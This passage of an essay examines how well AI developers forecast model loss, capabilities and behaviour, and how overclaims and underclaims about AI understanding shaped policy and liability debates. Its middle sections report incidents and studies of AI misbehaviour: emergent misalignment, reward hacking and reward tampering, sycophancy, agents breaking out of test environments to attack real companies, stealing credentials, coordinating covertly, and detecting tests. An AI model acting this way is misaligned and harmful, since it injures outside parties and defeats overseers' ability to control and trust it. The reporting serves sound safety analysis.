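Five forecasts are too few to judge anybody by, and a developer could get an excellent score by predicting only things that are nearly certain. Scores are therefore comparable only when people answer the same questions. AI developers also seldom publish probabilities, which is a larger problem. For most of the record, we can only compare what they said beforehand, and how specific it was, with what happened.

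### Training loss

Developers' best predictions are of pretraining loss, a number that means little to most users. Also called log-perplexity, it measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of such probabilities for every token in the test text. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and the loss is about 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

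Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, C:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

Researchers use curves called scaling laws to predict a model's loss from C, the amount of computing used to train it. One such curve is loss = aC^(−b) + c. Researchers fit the constants a, b and c to results from small models, and c is the loss that no amount of computing removes. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 1, with C counted in multiples of the smallest training run. The smallest run has a loss of 2.00, and runs 10, 100 and 1,000 times as large have losses of 1.79, 1.63 and 1.50. Each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by less than the one before. For a run 10,000 times as large as the largest of these, the curve predicts a loss of about 1.20.

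OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains the best-known example of a developer forecasting a model's loss. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate, though it was based only on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This was a considerable achievement, and it is useful because developers can't afford to train a model of that size several times to find out which settings work.

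In November, Pachocki (2026) published a longer record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, with the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, again on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it went from falling by about 2% a year to falling by about 14%. Anyone who extended the old line nine months beyond February would have expected the loss to drop by less than 0.02, but on the new line it dropped by about 0.12.

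The factor of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz mentions two further doubts. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

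In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a fairly mundane explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, in a model code-named Spud that appeared around March 2026. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's account quite well, although the two companies measure loss on different data.

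A scaling law relates loss to computing power for a given training method and contains no dates, so the bend doesn't show that scaling laws failed. OpenAI may have predicted each of these models' loss before training it. The error came from extending a trend line from past years, which was all outsiders could do. To score OpenAI's own predictions, they would need the forecasts it made before each training run as well as the results.

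Pachocki also thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. Nobody will be able to score this forecast, because it uses the word "could" without giving a probability.

### From loss to overall capability

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. Yudkowsky was nearly right when he said of OpenAI's chart, in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". The exception is one capability that OpenAI predicted in the GPT-4 report, which was how often the model would solve programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval. OpenAI based the forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast did well on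 all the groups except the easiest, where GPT-4 scored lower than predicted. But OpenAI made this forecast from computing power and the results of smaller models rather than from the loss, and no list exists of which skills appear at which loss.

Pretraining loss and a model's final capability can be only loosely connected. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining but doesn't reflect anything the model learns afterwards. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is well placed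 to judge the measure's limits, having led the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous.

The capability scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Past scores can differ by a couple of points between sources; Epoch's own table gives o3 about 147. In September 2026 the group estimated that the record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.4 Pro held the record in March 2026 with 158.6. Extending the trend from there gives about 165.5 for early September and 168 for early November. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, scored 169, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The range of uncertainty around one score is usually three to six points wide, so noise could explain the gap between Astra's score and the trend. Fable's score is harder to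 explain that way, because the trend would not have reached 174 until the spring of 2027.

An error of five months is still not bad for a forecast made by extending a straight line. The method fails when the slope changes, as it did in 2024. Epoch AI separately found that capabilities began improving faster around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One of its four measures, which gives a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no change. Recent training hasn't concentrated on those conditions.

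nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments that began in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. People have credited the second change to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Under nostalgebraist's, Anthropic's new slope should stay roughly straight, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development the slope could go on getting steeper. Fable 5.2's score fits the second story a little better, but one model isn't enough to decide.

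METR's measure of progress has had a similar history. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a skilled person) that the model completes about half the time. It first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update that puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. If the horizon starts at one hour, after two years it would reach about 11 hours at the first rate and about 116 hours at the second. To METR's credit, its original report mentioned that doubling might have sped up to every three to five months, based on only six data points, but people mostly quoted the seven-month figure.

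Forecasts of overall capability may also soon be harder to score, because scoring them depends on measuring the outcome. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Particular skills and habits

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks, much as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down but not which ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives the example of a task called hindsight neglect, which describes a bet and asks whether it was wise. If the bet was foolish, the right answer is that it was foolish, even if it happened to win. Earlier models had done worse at this task as they grew, so someone extending the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did better.

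Behaviour is harder to predict than skill. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They gave GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave alarming answers about 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave harmful advice and expressed admiration for Nazis. The original GPT-4o did none of this on the same questions. In another version of the experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model trained on those examples did not start giving alarming answers, even though the code was just as insecure.

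Before they published, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, some real and some plausible inventions, and asked how much each would surprise them. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the remarks about Hitler.

This is a good design that too few people copy. A result tends to look obvious once somebody knows it, but the researchers rating these results couldn't tell which were real, so they couldn't adjust their expectations to fit. They rated their surprise rather than giving probabilities, so their answers can't be used to compute a Brier score. The ratings show that specialists in exactly this subject didn't expect the result. The people who ran the experiment didn't expect it either and found it by accident.

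By 2026 researchers could use the surprise to design experiments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that started from the hypothesis that training on tasks a model can pass by cheating may produce much wider misbehaviour. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly.

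A narrow bad habit again led to broad bad behaviour, but this time the researchers had expected something like this. The experiment shows that cheating in training can cause such behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what caused any particular failure in a released model, and Anthropic accepts that cheating isn't the only cause.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, then began withdrawing it three days later. The following week, OpenAI published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

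Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. The trial result makes sense in hindsight, because people like flattery. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results and released the model. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

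Researchers had foreseen sycophancy as a general problem and had been publishing tests for it since 2022, and OpenAI's own guidelines for its models prohibited it. OpenAI nevertheless didn't test for it before this release, and gave more weight to measurements of other things than to a warning from people who had talked to the model. OpenAI later thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. That explanation is plausible, and somebody could have worked it out in advance by considering what people give a thumbs-up to.

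### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's four incidents began with a more ordinary failure, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. The models were looking for a hidden string in a fictional company's network. The prompt told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of the misunderstanding they were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed in the first three cases.

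In the first case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 took a less direct route. It found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist, so it wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, Python's public package registry. Opening a PyPI account required an email address, and getting one required a phone number. The model tried and failed to get money for a phone number, but eventually found an email provider that didn't require one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials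 the model stole and used. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic had partly foreseen the behaviour. The company identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task, and points out that it had described both in earlier system cards. But those descriptions did not include even a rough forecast of how often the tendencies would lead to harm, or under what conditions.

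Nobody had checked for an open connection, which was the condition that mattered. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to that and related work, but it concedes that "What this work missed was evaluations". It generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, after the fact. It began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and by the next day had found all three cases, evidence of which had been in its logs since April. Neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

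The first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had gone wrong, or about one in 23,500. Most of those runs, like most of the 481 million transcripts in the later search, may have given the model no way to reach a real target. In the incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, as was then its normal practice, and Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The tasks differed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the failure looks much more common when the model has the opportunity. A forecast based on the lower rate would have been badly wrong for any customer who gave the model a live internet connection.

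Anthropic's account of the incidents also changed quickly. On 30 July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). On 31 August it described them as a failure of operational security as well as two alignment issues. In September it added the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. The July statement was still accurate because it said that Anthropic had found three incidents, not that only three had occurred.

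### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The disclosure that set off Anthropic's search concerned a more serious case. Several OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment sealed off from the internet. They used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Willison (2026), they were trying to get the solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

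Whether anyone predicted the behaviour in the HuggingFace hack depends on how precise a prediction has to be. Mowshowitz thinks it was foreseen in detail. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he calls it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. He suggests that readers would have dismissed it as too obvious in a story.

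For years, people who worry about AI have argued that a capable system with a narrow goal would treat barriers and rules as obstacles, and that several such systems might cooperate. The incident is evidence for that view and against anyone who called it science fiction. But these predictions mostly came without a date or a probability. A prediction that something will happen eventually can't be proved wrong, so it deserves less credit when it comes true. The sceptics' position was no easier to score. A dated probability would have been more useful than either, such as a statement in January 2026 that there was a 30% chance of a model escaping a sealed test and attacking a real company by the end of the year.

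OpenAI sealed the environment, which implies that somebody there had considered what the models might reach if it were open. The company missed a vulnerability, which is forgivable because nobody knew about it. It is harder to excuse an arrangement in which an attack could go on for days. Anthropic similarly concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence when it needed several.

Both companies were surprised by failures during testing, where people tend not to look for danger. Tests are meant to discover what a model might do later, and most pre-release forecasts are about customers' use of it.

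### Forecasting behaviour after release

Some researchers have tried to use pre-release tests to forecast how a model will behave in use. A developer may test a few thousand requests, while the public will send millions. To address this gap, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), estimated the probability that each test request would produce a harmful answer, even when that probability was far too small to show up in ordinary testing. They then examined how the highest probability in the set rose as the set grew.

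As a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million requests will have a one-in-100 chance, and somebody will probably see the harmful answer soon after release. Jones and colleagues found that such extrapolations worked for several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, when the number of requests grew by up to a thousand times.

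This is a success in predicting failure modes, but it depends on the test requests resembling what people will send and on the developer already knowing which behaviour to look for. The method could have produced a useful forecast about chemistry questions, but it would not have predicted the break-ins, because their unusual feature was a network connection rather than the wording of a request.

OpenAI researchers described a more direct approach in late 2025. They took people's past conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. Using real conversations makes the sample closer to actual use and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Such signs are a growing problem with purpose-built tests. In METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor report that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from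 capability tests. The method revealed GPT-5.1's habit of using a web tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, which nobody had written a test for. However, replaying old conversations does little to predict how people will use abilities that the earlier models lacked.

Pre-release scores can also mislead about how useful a model will be. *Notes* summarises a METR study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which AI agents repair real software and automatic tests check the repairs. The study found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed. A developer that predicted an agent's value to programmers from its score would have overestimated that value by a factor of about two.

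### What gets reported

These cases are not a fair sample, because the press rarely covers a model that did what its developer expected. Suppose a company makes 200 predictions about a model and gets 190 right, and the press covers eight of the ten wrong predictions and two of the right ones. A reader who follows the news will see the company fail eight times in ten, though its true failure rate is 5%.

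Failures that a developer predicts and prevents are even less visible. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible and restarted from an earlier version. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. These successes became public only because Anthropic was explaining its failures in the same article.

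Other omissions make developers look better at forecasting than they are. Companies choose which of their forecasts to publish, usually after they know the results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report illustrates its coding forecast with a plot of one of the six groups of problems, where the forecast was very accurate, though it also reports that the forecast missed on the easiest group. Some failures go uncounted, as the fourth break-in nearly did. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases. A developer could remove most of them by publishing a list of forecasts with probabilities before each release and scoring all of them a year later.

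### The 2027 target

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. People sometimes quote this as a prediction, which isn't quite fair, because a company can sensibly aim at something it has only a modest chance of reaching. In the same essay he did make a forecast, betting "strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. That forecast comes due between 2030 and 2035, and nobody can score it without first replacing "strongly" with a probability.

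The target is also hard to score because Amodei didn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems". A reasonable test would be to list the serious problems that emerge in a model's first year and count how many a study of its internals had flagged before release. "Most" would mean more than half. "Reliably" would mean getting that result for several models in a row, with few enough false alarms that people could still act on the warnings.

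The field was not close to meeting that standard in December 2026. The Jacobian lens can reveal a word like "manipulation" that appears nowhere in a model's output, which was impossible when Amodei wrote. But the most helpful tool for finding AuditBench's planted flaws didn't look at model internals. Real failures were also found without interpretability. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery, and Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching transcripts. It planned to inspect the models' internal states afterwards to learn whether they had known that their targets were real. That is a worthwhile use of interpretability, but it diagnoses failures that have already been found, and the target was to detect them.

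Anthropic has almost certainly missed its target if "by 2027" meant the beginning of the year. If it meant the end, more than twelve months remain, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research, so past progress may be a poor guide. It seems defensible to forecast about a 10% chance that the company will meet a reasonable version of the target by December 2027. If Anthropic succeeds, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81.

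## How overclaims and underclaims distort policy

When a government relies on a wrong claim about how well people understand AI models, other people suffer the consequences. A wrong forecast about Anthropic's interpretability target, by contrast, would only worsen the forecaster's Brier score. An invented example gives some idea of how much harm a government's mistake could do.

Suppose a new model could cause $400 million worth of harm. Extra testing would cost $10 million, and a ban would cost $100 million in lost benefits. Either measure would prevent the harm. If the chance of harm is p, doing nothing costs $400p million on average. Compared with doing nothing, testing is therefore better when p is above 2.5%, and a ban is better when p is above 25%.

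| Belief about the risk | Average cost of doing nothing | Is testing worth 10? | Is a ban worth 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, after an overclaim | 2 | No | No |
| 5%, the true risk | 20 | Yes | No |
| 30%, after an underclaim | 120 | Yes | Yes |

A minister who hears that researchers have solved the black-box problem might put the risk at 0.5% and cancel the testing, which saves 10 but leaves the public with an average loss of 20. If the minister hears instead that nobody knows anything about the model, they might put the risk at 30% and ban the model, giving up 100 to avoid an average loss of 20.

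The ban needs one more mistaken belief, because even at 30% testing would prevent the same harm for a tenth of the price. Suppose the minister thinks that testing prevents only a share s of the harm. The ban then looks better than testing when

100 < 10 + (1 − s) × 120

which is true only if s is below 25%. So an underclaim leads to a ban mostly by persuading people that tests reveal very little.

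In this example, cancelling the tests wastes 10 compared with testing, and the ban wastes 90. But if the harm were valued at 4,000, cancelling the tests would waste 190. People who worry mainly about enormous harms therefore have more reason to fear overclaims.

These hypothetical ministers believe whatever they last heard, but real ministers hear from hundreds of people, and it is hard to show that any single claim changed what they did.

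### The "resolved" claim in Washington and London

Showing that a statement influenced a decision requires evidence that the decision-makers received it and some sign that they used it, such as a citation or a changed draft. Even with that evidence, they might have made the same decision without the statement.

In a written statement for a US Senate forum in December 2023, Casado told senators that the AI industry had solved the black-box problem. The forum was one of nine, at which the senators heard from more than 150 experts. In May 2024, their Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a policy roadmap. Some laws can be satisfied only if people know how an automated system works, and in those cases, the senators wrote, "the opaque nature of some AI systems may be unacceptable". They asked Senate committees to explore when an explainability requirement might be necessary, and listed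 explainability among the research topics to fund. They would have been unlikely to do this if they thought the problem was solved.

In Britain, the claim reached the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which heard from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), cites Andreessen Horowitz several times, mostly on competition, and quotes the firm's warning against letting large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel". But the committee did not adopt the firm's account of the science. It called language models "very complex and poorly understood", and warned that if one failed while running a water or electricity network, its black-box nature could make the fault extremely difficult to fix. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

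The firm got some of what it wanted. The committee told the government not to stifle low-risk open models and called concerns about existential risk exaggerated. Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* reports that the committee's chair, Tina Stowell, later urged ministers to avoid policies that limit open-source AI. But witnesses from Mozilla.ai, Hugging Face and Stability AI had also argued for openness, so the committee had plenty of other reasons to support it.

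Andreessen Horowitz also had access to the people writing the policy. In *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*, Casado (2024) interviewed Young, one of the roadmap's four authors, on stage at the firm's own summit about two months before the roadmap came out. Such access may well matter more than one sentence in a written statement, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded Young about black boxes, given what the roadmap says about them.

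By July 2025 the US government was much friendlier to the firm's views on regulation and open models, but it still didn't repeat the claim. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the inner workings of the most advanced systems as "poorly understood". According to the plan, experts understand language models in outline but "often cannot explain" a particular answer, which "can make it hard to predict" what a system will do. This description is well calibrated because it distinguishes knowing the outline from knowing the details, and explaining from predicting, and because "often" and "can" allow for exceptions.

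The White House responded with a plan for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a hackathon to test AI systems, and more work on evaluations. The same plan calls for removing regulations that hinder AI. The senators had described the models in much the same way but were considering new requirements, so governments can start from an accurate description of what people understand and still choose quite different policies.

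In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) attribute American policy's shift from pausing AI to winning a race partly to China's rapid progress. Nothing in the public record suggests that the "resolved" claim changed either inquiry. It may have persuaded people who don't publish reports, such as legislators' staff, or helped in the later fight over California's safety bill, but this is conjecture.

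Overclaims about computers have changed official decisions elsewhere. The Lords committee mentions the scandal over Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, as a cautionary tale. The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was reliable, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody showed otherwise. More than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The sub-postmasters couldn't inspect the software, and the courts heard mostly from the organisation that ran it, whereas the senators could ask 150 other people.

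### Underclaims as grounds for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter described AI systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The claim that no one can understand these systems is defensible if it refers to their internals, but the claim that no one can predict them is an underclaim, because about a week earlier OpenAI had published its accurate forecast of GPT-4's training loss.

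The laboratories did not pause, so the letter failed in its stated aim. Its other effects are harder to identify. Casado and colleagues think that talk of doom captured the debate, and they blame executive orders for chilling innovation. President Biden signed the main order in October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Some of the officials who wrote the order had no doubt read the letter, but they had also used ChatGPT, which may have influenced them more.

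The case for a halt doesn't need the underclaim. The argument that Yudkowsky and Soares make runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can tell from the internals of a much smarter AI what it would aim for.
2. Tests of its behaviour would not settle the matter, because it could behave well until people could no longer stop it.
3. People would not get a second attempt.
4. Therefore nobody should build one yet.

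The first premise is narrow and well supported. Most critics dispute the second or third, or doubt that such an AI would have bad aims. A campaigner who instead says that nobody understands anything about these models replaces the argument's strongest premise with one that a single traced circuit refutes. Listeners may then think the whole argument has failed.

### Underclaims as a reason not to regulate

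Some people accept that neural networks are poorly understood and conclude that governments should stay out. In his Hyperdimensional essay *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, compares neural networks to markets and evolution, which produce order that nobody designed. He draws on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that some systems can't be predicted by any shortcut. Even someone with perfect information would have to work through every step to find out what such a system will do. If neural networks are like this, no short explanation of one will be complete.

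Ball concludes only that regulations that expect perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well", and he expects engineers to make the models fairly predictable, perhaps even very predictable. Regulators can require a developer to test a model's outputs, report accidents and guard the weights against theft without a theory of how the model works, just as governments regulated aspirin for decades before Vane explained how it works. Ball's conclusion therefore doesn't support a comment under the essay which declares that regulators are completely out of their depth and will fail.

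A House of Commons committee reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. According to Wired-Gov, a site that carries British government announcements, the committee thought the reasoning behind an AI model's output might be unknowable, and concluded in 2024 that people must test the outputs more strongly if they cannot view the reasoning.

The argument from hopelessness also came up in the fight over SB 1047, the California bill that Andreessen Horowitz opposed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to test for and reduce the risk of critical harm. A group of Democrats in Congress wrote a letter opposing it. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters, objects that the letter implied such requirements were not yet possible, although many leading laboratories had already promised the White House to do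 similar things. This is an effective reply to the claim that developers can't test at all, but a weaker one to the claim that the tests don't yet show much, since a company can promise to run a test that doesn't work.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. The argument that testing was premature may have helped create opposition, but it was not the main reason he gave.

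### Harm that nobody could foresee

An underclaim could also help a developer after an accident. In negligence law, people generally have to pay only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, so the developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did.

Legal scholars have taken this possibility seriously for a decade. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) discusses C-Path, a program that learned to judge breast cancer from images of tissue. Doctors had not expected its finding that the tissue around the tumour was a better guide to a patient's prospects than the cancer cells themselves. The surprise was welcome, but Scherer points out that a court might treat what a system learned after its release as a separate cause of harm, and so leave victims without compensation. One reply he offers is that the makers wanted a system that would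 find things they hadn't thought of, so they intended it to be unpredictable even if they didn't intend the particular result.

Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) is about the doctors, drivers and financial advisers who rely on AI. Selbst argues that AI puts inscrutable, statistically derived code between a person's decision and its consequences. A doctor may be unable to tell which of a program's recommendations is wrong, which makes it difficult to say what a careful doctor would have done differently.

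The defence has limits because courts often ask only whether somebody could have foreseen the general kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, the maker of the imaginary legal model could certainly have known that it would invent court cases, though not which ones.

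People sometimes do much to cause the behaviour that surprises them. Salvaggio describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude handle documents from the trial of an imaginary drug, Zenavex, and told it to "act boldly in service of your values". The model tried to report the fictional company to the authorities. A business that gave a model the same instruction in actual use would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen bold behaviour.

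System cards weaken the defence further. A developer that has published a description of a model's recklessness, as Anthropic had before its models broke into real systems, can't easily say later that nobody expected recklessness. Unfortunately, this means a developer that looks for problems and publishes them may appear to have foreseen more than one that never looked. The law partly corrects for this by holding developers to what a reasonable developer would have found.

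American courts sometimes decide what counts as reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability of the harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L

With the numbers from the start of this section, 10 is less than 0.05 × 400 = 20, so a developer that skipped the testing was negligent. If the developer persuades the court that 0.5% was a reasonable estimate beforehand, 10 is more than 0.005 × 400 = 2, so it was not negligent. Much of a trial about AI could therefore depend on what somebody understood, or should have understood, before the release.

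Lawmakers can write rules that depend less on what developers could foresee. SB 1047's supporters accepted that not all harms could be foreseen and argued that this was a reason to require careful testing. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms however careful it was. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, make manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. But a manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. If an AI developer uses this defence, its own past statements will be part of the evidence.

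### The Pentagon and Claude

One dispute about what a developer can know and control has already reached the courts. Anthropic sold Claude to the US Department of War (the Pentagon) under contracts that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

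Anthropic's position on weapons rested partly on Amodei's claim that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Seven months earlier, the White House had similarly warned in its action plan that unpredictability made advanced AI hard to use in defence.

According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority of the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This seems at first to contradict Amodei, since the company either can control what Claude does or can't.

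Both claims can be true because they require very different amounts of understanding. Anthropic can make a model refuse a whole class of requests by training it on examples of refusal, but to make a weapon reliable, it would have to know how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried. How far Anthropic could alter a copy of Claude already running on military computers is a separate question, which depends more on who holds the weights and who installs the updates than on how well Anthropic understands the model.

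On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that continued use of Claude presented a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. That finding concerns whether the department had enough grounds under the law. It is not proof that Claude is unreliable, that Anthropic can steer it precisely, or that Anthropic would sabotage a customer.

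On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. If a supplier counts as a risk just because it can change its product, the same reasoning could apply to almost any company that updates its software. A federal court in California had already found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

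The two sides disagreed about who decides what the military may do with a model, and they would probably have disagreed about that even if Claude had been well understood. It would therefore be a stretch to blame any of this on an overclaim or an underclaim.

### Laws against misleading statements

Several kinds of law penalise false claims about AI, though they cover only some of the people who make them.

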